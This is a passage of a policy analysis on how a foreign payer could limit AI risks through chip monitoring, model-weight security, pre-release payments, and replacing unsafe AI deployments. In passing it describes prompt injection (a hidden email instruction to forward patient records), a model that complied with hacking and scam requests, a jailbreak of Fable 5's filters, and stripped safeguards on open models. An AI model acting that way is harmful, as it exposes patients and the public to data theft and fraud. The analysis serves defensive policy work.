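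Stopping new chips from arriving is usually a better use of money than buying them back. Halving chip smuggling into China in 2025 would have kept out 240,000 H100 equivalents, and buying that many afterwards at $31,000 each would have cost $7.4 billion.

Scher and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's total they are. Their figures support this. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most their draft agreement would allow for training a model. At the same speed, 660,000 would need 25 minutes if their owners could link them together. A buyback that collected 95 percent of them would leave 33,000, which could pass the limit in about eight hours.

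The old chips therefore still matter, but a payer would have to cut off the supply of new chips first and then buy nearly all the old ones. Otherwise it would spend tens of billions of dollars removing chips that China could replace in two years.

### Keeping the chips in use

A payer can avoid most of the purchase price if the owner keeps the chips and agrees to conditions, much as research reactors kept running after switching to safer fuel.

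Wealthy states could pay to build a few monitored data centers and move scattered chips into them. The chips' owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so housing 660,000 H100s would take about 900 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient B200s with the same total computing power would need about 630 megawatts. At a rough $10 million per megawatt, the data centers would cost $6 billion to $9 billion, well below the $20 billion buyout, and the owners would keep earning from their chips. But they would have to trust whoever ran the sites not to copy their models or data.

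The payer could also ask owners to use their chips only to run existing models, not to train new ones. Most commercial users could accept this, but the distinction is hard to enforce because developers train new models on the output of existing ones. Scher and colleagues also concede that controls on training are not enough if a model that is dangerous to run already exists. This is more of a concern in late 2026 than when they wrote, because labs already restrict some models for their hacking ability.

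Some chips are better suited to running models than to training them. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China with about 15 percent of the H200's computing speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running models, though much worse at training them. Replacing 100,000 H100s with H20s at $12,000 each would cost $1.2 billion and cut the holder's training compute by 85 percent. The payer could recover much or perhaps all of that money by reselling the H100s. This kind of conversion is the closest equivalent to the switch from HEU to LEU. But it would not stop a holder from running dangerous models, and enough H20s could still train one. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in computing power to 224,000 H100s.

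Under a lease, the payer or one of its companies would own the chips and could demand them back. The holder might refuse to return them, so the payer should ask for a deposit. Compute that costs $14,600 today should cost about $6,600 in three years if chips keep improving by 30 percent a year. A deposit of $7,000 per H100e would then be enough to make a holder return the chips after a three-year lease, provided it could buy new ones. If export controls prevented that, the old chips would be worth more to the holder, so the deposit would have to be larger.

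A simpler option is to lease the holder chips located in another country, since their owner can switch off access. At the $15,000 a year per H100e that OpenAI paid, 660,000 H100e would rent for about $10 billion a year. A payer offering a 20 percent discount in exchange for surrendered chips would spend $2 billion a year. A holder that depended on its chips for defense would probably refuse, for fear of losing access in a crisis.

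The last option is for the payer to replace old chips with new ones that have built-in safeguards, such as checks on their location or on the size of a training run. Matching 660,000 H100e with B200s would cost about $10 billion and cut the owners' electricity use by about a third. Owners of smuggled chips might also welcome hardware that Nvidia is willing to repair. The payer would need a cut-off date, though, or people would smuggle chips in order to trade them.

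Chips with safeguards strong enough for this don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that designing safeguards that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. They say they know of little progress since. They think engineers could add safeguards to old chips within one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Holders may also not want chips with safeguards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, and China later restricted imports of the chip.

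### The chip article of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement contains the most detailed plan for monitored sites. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Article V covers any set of chips with more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, if the chips stand together, share a fast connection or work on the same task. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and send a register of them to a new international body. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and the country would update it every 90 days.

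Countries would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as broken and keep using it.

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to spare hobbyists while stopping serious training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit equals about 50 to 160 home computers. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training would require approval.

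But because the limit is set in compute rather than chips or money, it applies to smaller owners each year. In 2025 it was equivalent to about $500,000 of hardware. A server with eight B200s, containing about $300,000 worth of chips, now exceeds the limit, and many university departments could own one. Inspectors would also have the most trouble finding small clusters.

The 120-day deadline also looks tight. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but acknowledge that moving smaller clusters may require new buildings. Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to turn an empty Memphis factory into the first stage of its Colossus data center, and that was exceptionally fast.

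Under the draft, companies would keep their chips. Large data centers would stay privately owned and in place, with inspectors present, and could run existing models or do work unrelated to AI. Only smaller clusters would have to move. Not having to buy the chips keeps the cost down. If 72 percent of the world's 52 million H100e are in the United States, buying the U.S. share at the B200 price would cost about $550 billion.

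In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Constitution lets the government seize private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. It is unclear how much the government would owe for monitoring alone. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a California regulation letting union organizers onto farms was a taking, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not. A company that had to hand over its servers to be moved would probably have a stronger claim than one that had to admit inspectors.

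None of the article's seven paragraphs mentions payment, so chip owners elsewhere would depend on their own country's law for compensation. A government that had to pay to move the chips, or face angry companies, would have a reason to overlook some of the chips. Foreign money for transport and new buildings would weaken that reason and cost far less than buying the chips.

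## Could model weights be secured or withdrawn?

Because model weights are easy to copy, what a payer can buy depends on who already has them. The developer may have the only copy, someone may have stolen a copy, or the developer may have published the weights for anyone to download.

### Weights that only the developer has

A payer can provide security assistance by helping a developer keep its weights private. The usual standard is the five-level security scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

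| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, commercial security software, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defense |
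| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

Reaching level 3 mostly means keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people near them. Staff work with the weights through simple programs that don't give them the file. At level 4 the lab stops relying on general-purpose hardware for its key protections and builds them into special equipment, such as a device that physically limits how fast data can leave. Copying out three trillion weights, at one byte each, would take under seven hours over a line that carries a gigabit a second. Over a line a hundred times slower it would take four weeks, and that line could still carry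 about 200,000 words of text a second. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits interfere with legitimate use. A small lab could probably work within them, but a lab with hundreds of millions of users sends out far more text than that.

In 2024, RAND judged that labs could not yet reach security level 5 (SL5) and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on requirements that labs must plan years ahead, such as new buildings and hardware, so even a generous payer couldn't get them met quickly.

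Labs are well short of that. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically targeted it. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a speaker guesses that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that a lab at that level can keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a simpler failure, a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but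 the contractor was still a weak point.

Labs underinvest in security partly because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. If a theft would cost the lab $500 million, the upgrade saves the lab only $30 million a year on average, so the lab won't buy it. If the theft would also do $5 billion of damage to everyone else, the upgrade saves them an average of $300 million a year. An outside payer could make the upgrade worthwhile for the lab by contributing a little over $70 million a year, far less than the damage avoided.

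Nobody knows those probabilities. Some of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. A payer can confirm that a lab has installed the equipment, but can't measure how much safer the weights have become.

The experts did agree on confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities*, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's writers work for a company that sells security services to labs, but neither item looks self-serving. Both suit a foreign payer well, because the payer could fund the development once and let labs buy the result, without sending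 anyone into the labs.

### Who would let a foreign state help?

Other kinds of help are harder to accept. A foreign government that helps a lab find weaknesses in its defenses could exploit them. RAND's measures make such help even harder to accept at higher security levels. At level 4, the lab should keep sensitive details of its security secret and vet investors and others with influence over it, presumably including a foreign government that funds it. At level 5, its hardware and software should come from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source.

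A French or South Korean lab might accept American help anyway, since its government already relies on the United States for defense. A Chinese lab almost certainly wouldn't. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Chinese officials have raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law, so a manager who let foreign engineers in would be taking a serious risk. Chinese labs also have less to protect, because open-weight models need protection only until their release. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of China's known frontier models are open-weight, though ByteDance's Doubao models are an exception.

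In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare ways for the American government to raise security at its own country's labs. They expect binding standards, with inspections and penalties, to be the most effective option and the most burdensome for firms. A payer can't impose such standards on a foreign lab, but it could use another option they consider, buying AI services only from developers that meet its security standard. This costs little but affects only labs that want the payer's business.

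### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examines four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*.

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would probably have hit America. Its officials described the idea openly, including in a speech in December 1962, and Soviet engineers could then design their own. Russia received far more help in the 1990s, when American and Russian engineers worked together to guard warheads and bomb material. China asked for help with locks in the same decade, but the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing details of American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did cooperate for a few years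 on guarding nuclear material, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the work.

After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, according to a 2007 New York Times report, but it did not share its own weapon locks. Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that experts need to know each other before their governments can cooperate. It argues that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances otherwise favored it. That fits Semipalatinsk, where Hecker's friendship with a Russian laboratory director got the work started. But what the Americans shared also differed between cases, and a working lock reveals much more about the weapon around it than an idea in a speech does. Four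 cases are too few to separate the effect of earlier contact from the effect of what was shared.

Payers can share security ideas even with rivals. RAND's security levels are public, so Chinese labs can follow them without permission. Sharing equipment and engineers requires more trust.

American officials also held back because they feared that Pakistan would keep more weapons ready to fire if it had better control over them. Suppose a lock halves the chance that someone fires a given weapon without permission. If the state then keeps three times as many weapons ready, the total risk rises by half.

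Something similar could happen with AI. Several labs have published policies that require stronger security before they develop or deploy more capable models. A payer that funds better security at such a lab may therefore also help it release a more dangerous model sooner. If competition would have pushed the lab ahead regardless of its policy, the payer gets better security without speeding up development.

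RAND's commentary on China also warns that safety methods can make models more capable, and suggests starting with topics such as incident reporting. Guarding weights carries less of that risk than most technical work because it doesn't make a model more capable, but it would also keep out the payer's own spies.

### Weights that someone has stolen

A payer can't usefully buy stolen weights back. A state that stole them for its own use has no reason to sell, and a criminal could sell a copy and keep another. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare paid hackers $22 million over stolen medical records, and within weeks a second group was demanding money for the same data.

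A payer could instead make the stolen copy less useful. To run a three-trillion-weight model, a thief needs enough chips to hold it in memory, which takes about 16 Nvidia B200s at one byte per weight. Those cost roughly $590,000. A lone hacker couldn't afford to buy them, but a criminal syndicate could, and either could rent them. To make renting harder, the payer could fund cloud companies to check who their customers are. It could also pay to repair the software that the model is good at attacking. If the thief is a state that keeps the weights secret, these repairs stay useful for longer, because only one new attacker has the model.

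In 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or possibly two, whose weights had already leaked permanently. The two were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

### Why recall fails

Publishing weights has the same effect as a leak, on a larger scale. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a payer somehow gets 99 percent of them to delete it, 100 people still have copies, and any one of them can spread the model again.

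Users also alter the models they download. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of versions of advanced open models there with every safeguard removed. Hundreds of such versions followed OpenAI's 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss. A developer paid to withdraw its model could delete its own page but not other people's copies. Companies that host open models could stop serving them, which would affect ordinary customers, but somebody planning an attack would run a private copy.

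### Paying before release

A payer that wants to limit an open-weight model therefore has to act before the developer publishes it. The mildest option is to pay for a delay. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, in which it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests. A payer could fund such tests at small labs for little money, though a developer might not welcome a bad result.

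Delay helps more when defenders can use the time. A few months is enough to fix many security holes in software. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that defending against a weaponized virus would take years at best. Developers are unlikely to wait that long, so to reduce biological risks, a payer would need to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or prevent its release altogether.

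Staged access gives trusted users the model first. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks suggest that those users should reach it through the developer's servers, as they did with Mythos Preview, because any copy handed out could leak. A payer could cover the cost of running the servers and checking the users.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and published as open weights in November. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

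Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models did not perform noticeably worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

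Filtering training data seems the best value of these options, since the developer can still publish the model and the public loses little. A payer would need access to the data to check the filtering, and the developer could keep an unfiltered version for itself or its government. Moonshot filtered its data without any known payment, so paying for it might have changed nothing.

### What the developer and its government would lose

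Paying a developer not to publish at all would cost much more. Cheung and Wang quote a manager at Zhipu, a Chinese lab whose main model was closed in 2024. The manager said that after DeepSeek's success, Zhipu decided publishing would make it better known and so bring in paying customers, and that American customers won't trust a Chinese company's closed service. To keep such a model private, a payer would have to make up for all the business that publishing would bring. The share of revenue that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek from outside companies that host their models could be a starting point for estimating the price.

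The Chinese government also benefits from publication. Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, and open release lets developers around the world improve the labs' models. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models whose weights they can see. Government, banks and the military can run the models offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new Chinese-led AI organization that promises to help developing countries, largely through access to models.

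Beijing hasn't dismissed the risks. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source at the Shanghai AI conference but, in the same speech, called for AI to stay secure and controllable. In September China's security minister, Chen Yixin, described Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Cheung and Wang see growing support for three tiers of rules. Developers would register basic models before publishing them, and the most advanced models would need a security review. Models that bear on national security would stay closed or have a very limited release. By August this was still a proposal, though the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the strongest models.

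Webster thinks Beijing will restrict model releases once it sees risks it can't reduce in other ways, and that Beijing expects American labs, which are about six months ahead, to run into those risks first. If so, foreign payments could do little. Before Beijing is alarmed, the payer would have to offer more than Beijing thinks its national strategy is worth, and afterwards Beijing would act without payment. Payments could make the most difference for models that endanger other countries much more than China. Biological weapons are a poor example, since a pandemic would reach China too. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on them may be possible for that reason.

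A payer would also have to weigh what others lose when an open model is withdrawn. Open models cost their users nothing except compute, and independent researchers can study them directly. Singapore's national AI program built one of its recent models on Qwen. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights on the grounds that they strengthen competition and help people develop safeguards. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, accepts much of this for models without dangerous capabilities but doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He opposes banning open models as a category and wants mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models, open or closed. Test results seem a better basis for payment than openness. If the United States paid to keep free Chinese models off the market, many users in poorer countries would suspect,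 with some reason, that it was protecting American companies.

### How soon someone could rebuild the model

Even a developer that kept its promise never to publish a model's weights would delay the spread of the capability only until somebody else could afford to train a similar model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold saving each year. Chips also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the cost of training a similar model falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year (2.83 × 1.3).

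RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. If that cost falls by almost three-quarters each year, matching GPT-4 would cost about $21 million after one year, $6 million after two and $1.6 million after three. DeepSeek reported a cost close to this, $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, a little over two years after OpenAI trained GPT-4. That figure leaves out research and failed experiments, but V3 was also the stronger model. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, matching it in two years would cost about $75 million at the same rate of decline, which many companies and most governments could pay.

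Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the frontier, though not past it. Distillation doesn't require the weights, so a lab at level 5 would still be exposed if it sold its model's answers to the public. Even after a developer withdraws a model, anyone who saved enough of its answers can use them to help train a replacement.

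## Could unsafe AI deployments abroad be replaced or repaired?

A payer can help particular users run something safer, even though it can't recall a published model. These users might include a hospital, ministry, power company or cloud provider whose AI model has weak safeguards or runs on a badly protected network.

Some of these weaknesses are easy to measure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that when American government testers asked one model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek for help with hacking and online scams, it complied every time. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests. Chinese models were also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. For example, an email to a hospital could contain hidden instructions to forward patient records, and a vulnerable AI assistant might follow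 them.

Replacing the hospital's model mainly protects the hospital and its patients, who would suffer most from a hijacking. It does little to protect strangers from scams, because scammers can download the same model. A cloud provider that rents an unguarded model to anyone is a greater danger to other countries, because many of its customers couldn't run such a model themselves.

Replacing or repairing an unsafe AI deployment is the closest thing to converting a research reactor that a payer might buy in AI. A hospital that wants its records summarized has no use for a model that helps scammers, just as reactor operators wanted neutrons and had no need for bomb-grade uranium.

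### Replacing Huawei

The United States has paid for a similar replacement at home. In 2020 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Only equipment that carriers had obtained by June 2020 qualified, so they could not buy more afterward and have the government pay to replace it.

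Congress provided $1.9 billion, only 38 percent of the $4.98 billion in cost estimates that the FCC approved. It let the FCC borrow the other $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years after the original appropriation. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects by mid-June. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that 26 companies received more time.

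Even with full funding, 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment in the latest round of updates, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Others lacked workers or were waiting for permits. The financial controls worked better. The FCC checked claims against a catalogue of standard prices and found that less than 0.1 percent of payments were improper. But when one company refused to let inspectors into two of its sites, the FCC proposed a fine of only $14,000.

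Swapping an AI model doesn't involve climbing towers, so it should be much faster. But the FCC was paying companies it also regulated, and a state paying for replacements abroad would have no such authority.

American loans have done less to keep Huawei out of other countries. In 2021 the US government's development bank offered up to $500 million to a group bidding for a phone licence in Ethiopia, on the condition that none of the money went to Huawei or ZTE. The group, led by the Kenyan company Safaricom, won the licence and later bought equipment from both Nokia and Huawei. Australia paid for most of an undersea cable to the Solomon Islands so that Huawei wouldn't build it, but in 2022 the islands' government borrowed $66 million from China for 161 Huawei phone towers. A payer that wants a safe network has to set conditions for the whole network, because a rule about its own money leaves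 the recipient free to buy unsafe equipment with other money.

### Help after an attack

In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The government refused to pay and declared a national emergency. Its tax and customs systems were down for weeks. The following March the United States pledged $25 million to improve the country's defenses, including a center to monitor government networks.

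In July 2022 hackers working for Iran attacked Albania, damaging government systems and forcing public services offline. An American military team spent about three months helping Albanian technicians look for intruders, and the United States pledged at least $25 million in aid. American investigators found that the hackers had got in 14 months before the attack through a flaw in Microsoft software. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2019 with an update that would have cost almost nothing to install.

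Both governments let American experts into sensitive networks, probably because they had just seen what an attack could do. Getting the same access before an attack would be harder. Even after the aid, hackers linked to Iran attacked Albania's parliament in December 2023 and its statistics institute soon afterwards.

### G42

The most ambitious replacement so far took place in the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Huawei supplied servers for G42's data centers, and American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology to China. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays a Financial Times report that in 2022 American intelligence agencies learned G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese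 air-to-air missiles. It is unclear whether G42 knew about the military use.

Fortune (2023) reported in December that G42 would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on its board. G42 agreed to move its data systems to Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft (2024) says the two companies signed a binding security agreement drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Lim (2024) reports that American officials welcomed the deal because it displaced Huawei.

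G42 announced its break with Huawei four months before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft's money can't fully explain the break. G42 seems to have acted mainly to get American chips and partners. The American government's incentive was therefore permission to buy the chips, which cost the government almost nothing to give.

What G42 removed is harder to confirm. The fullest account is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, based on an October 2024 visit by researchers from several American institutions. G42 told them it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though a company representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. The researchers relied on these accounts from two companies with an interest in the deal. The Emirati government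 paid some of the researchers' travel costs but did not fund the research itself.

They gave several reasons for doubt. China has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment but made no public complaint this time, which could point to a quiet understanding. G42's investments in Chinese companies reportedly went to a new fund, Lunate, that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which held 40 percent of the firm that builds Microsoft's data centers in the country, kept working with Huawei. Security at the one data center they toured looked like ordinary commercial practice, which is not designed to stop a determined state.

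The American permissions are better documented. Microsoft says its early licences let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into the UAE. The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reports that licences granted in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so the two sets of licences together cover roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2025 the United States also cleared G42 itself to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300-class systems, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The Middle East Institute (2026) notes that G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and urges the Commerce Department to publish them.

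G42 has announced a system that would continuously check where its American chips are and what they are doing. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it. But after a meeting in late March, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still exploring the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said a separate secure computing environment was already running.

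In July 2026 the United States let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

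The United States probably had reasons besides better security for granting these permissions. The UAE had supported it in the war with Iran and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. Democrats in Congress also pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency business months before the chip approvals. An administration official denied that the purchase and the approvals were connected, and nobody has established any wrongdoing.

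G42's experience would make another holder cautious. It gave up its Chinese supplier first, and the United States then asked for more before each new permission. G42 could still refuse, but it had fewer alternatives. One of its executives told the CSIS researchers that the cost of complying was driving customers to companies with looser rules. A payer could cover that cost if it wanted such controls to last.

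### A safer model that someone else can switch off

The simplest conversion for a hospital is subsidized access to a guarded model that the model's developer runs. Suppose the hospital uses 100 million tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) a day, and a guarded model costs $3 per million tokens against $0.50 for an unguarded one. The difference is $250 a day, or about $91,000 a year, so covering it for 1,000 such hospitals would cost about $91 million a year. If the payer stopped, many hospitals would presumably go back to the cheaper model, as some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11.

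Developers can already supply versions of very capable models with safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests, and Anthropic made it generally available. Neither was available three days later.

According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and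 Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organizations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting for it.

The technical justification for the order looks weak. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. The order's legal basis was also unsettled, since the models ran on American servers and never left the country. One customer sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order before the lawsuit could have helped anyone. A supplier's promise to fight such orders in court, which Microsoft has made to its European customers, therefore offers little protection against a sudden shutdown.

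The order can't have harmed many hospitals, because the models had been available for only three days and older ones kept working. But a similar order against a model that a hospital had used for a year would be serious. A service that is down for 18 days is available for 95 percent of the year. Cloud companies commonly promise 99.9 percent, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown gives other countries a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. An open-weight model on local machines keeps working whatever a foreign government decides, and the data stays on site. The owner can also inspect and adapt the model. But nobody outside will fix its weaknesses, some of which it has from the start. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to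 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

A payer could offer a third option, an open-weight model with good safeguards, installed on the holder's own machines.

| | Guarded model run from abroad | Unguarded open-weight model on local machines | Guarded open-weight model on local machines |
|---|---|---|---|
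| Can a foreign government switch it off? | Yes, overnight | No | No, though it could stop updates |
| Does data leave the site? | Usually | No | No |
| Does it resist hijacking? | Best of the three | Poorly | Fairly well |
| Who fixes new weaknesses? | The developer, for all users at once | The holder | The payer's engineers, if the holder installs the fixes |
| Can the holder remove the safeguards? | No | There are few to remove | Yes |

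Removable safeguards (the last row) are a serious problem when the user is a criminal, but they matter less for a hospital, which has no reason to remove them. The hospital's safeguards need to withstand malicious emails from outsiders, and a local model can have such safeguards. The best American open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, which should be good enough for most hospital work.

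The eight Nvidia B200 chips in one server cost about $300,000, or a little over three years of the subsidy in the example. The hospital would also need staff to run the server, so small hospitals might share one at a national data center. For a power company, the payer could subsidize a foreign service for daily use and keep a local model ready as a backup.

This option suits a cloud provider less well, because some of its customers will want the safeguards removed and it can earn money by agreeing. In that case, the payer would do better to fund hosted access or pay the provider to check its customers and keep filters in place.

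### Repairing what is already there

Replacing an unsafe AI deployment is often unnecessary. A hijacked assistant is dangerous mainly because of what it can access, so an attacker gains much less from one that can read patient records but can't send email. Engineers could restrict the assistant's permissions, require a person to approve risky actions and update the software around it without changing the model.

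A payer could also fund filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Few hospitals could build such filters themselves, so a shared team would have to write them and send out updates. Monitoring is more delicate because whoever reads the logs may see patient records. A national agency or local contractor paid with foreign money would be easier to accept than a foreign government's engineers.

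Users also need to know which models are safe. Just Security's article estimates that $60 million a year would fund robust testing at the American government's AI testing center, including regular tests of Chinese models. A small country could spend far less by sharing the work. The United States and nine other governments already exchange testing methods, and American and British testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together within days. A national institute would then mostly test models in local languages and publish advice for hospitals and ministries. It would need the freedom to publish its results. American testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but their results went unpublished for months because senior officials couldn't decide what to do with them.

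Response teams are a good use of a small budget, since one team can serve many countries and most governments will want help during an attack. A team that arrives only after an attack can't prevent the damage, so the payer should try to agree on access in advance and fund regular searches for intruders. Iran's hackers were inside Albania's network for 14 months, so even a yearly search would have had a chance of finding them.

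## How could a payer check that it got what it paid for?

A payer that can't tell whether the holder has cheated may end up paying for nothing. American officials had this problem throughout their work in Russia. They could check much of what they paid for, but for years Russia kept them out of the Defense Ministry's warhead storage sites and the plants that took warheads apart.

### What American monitors could see

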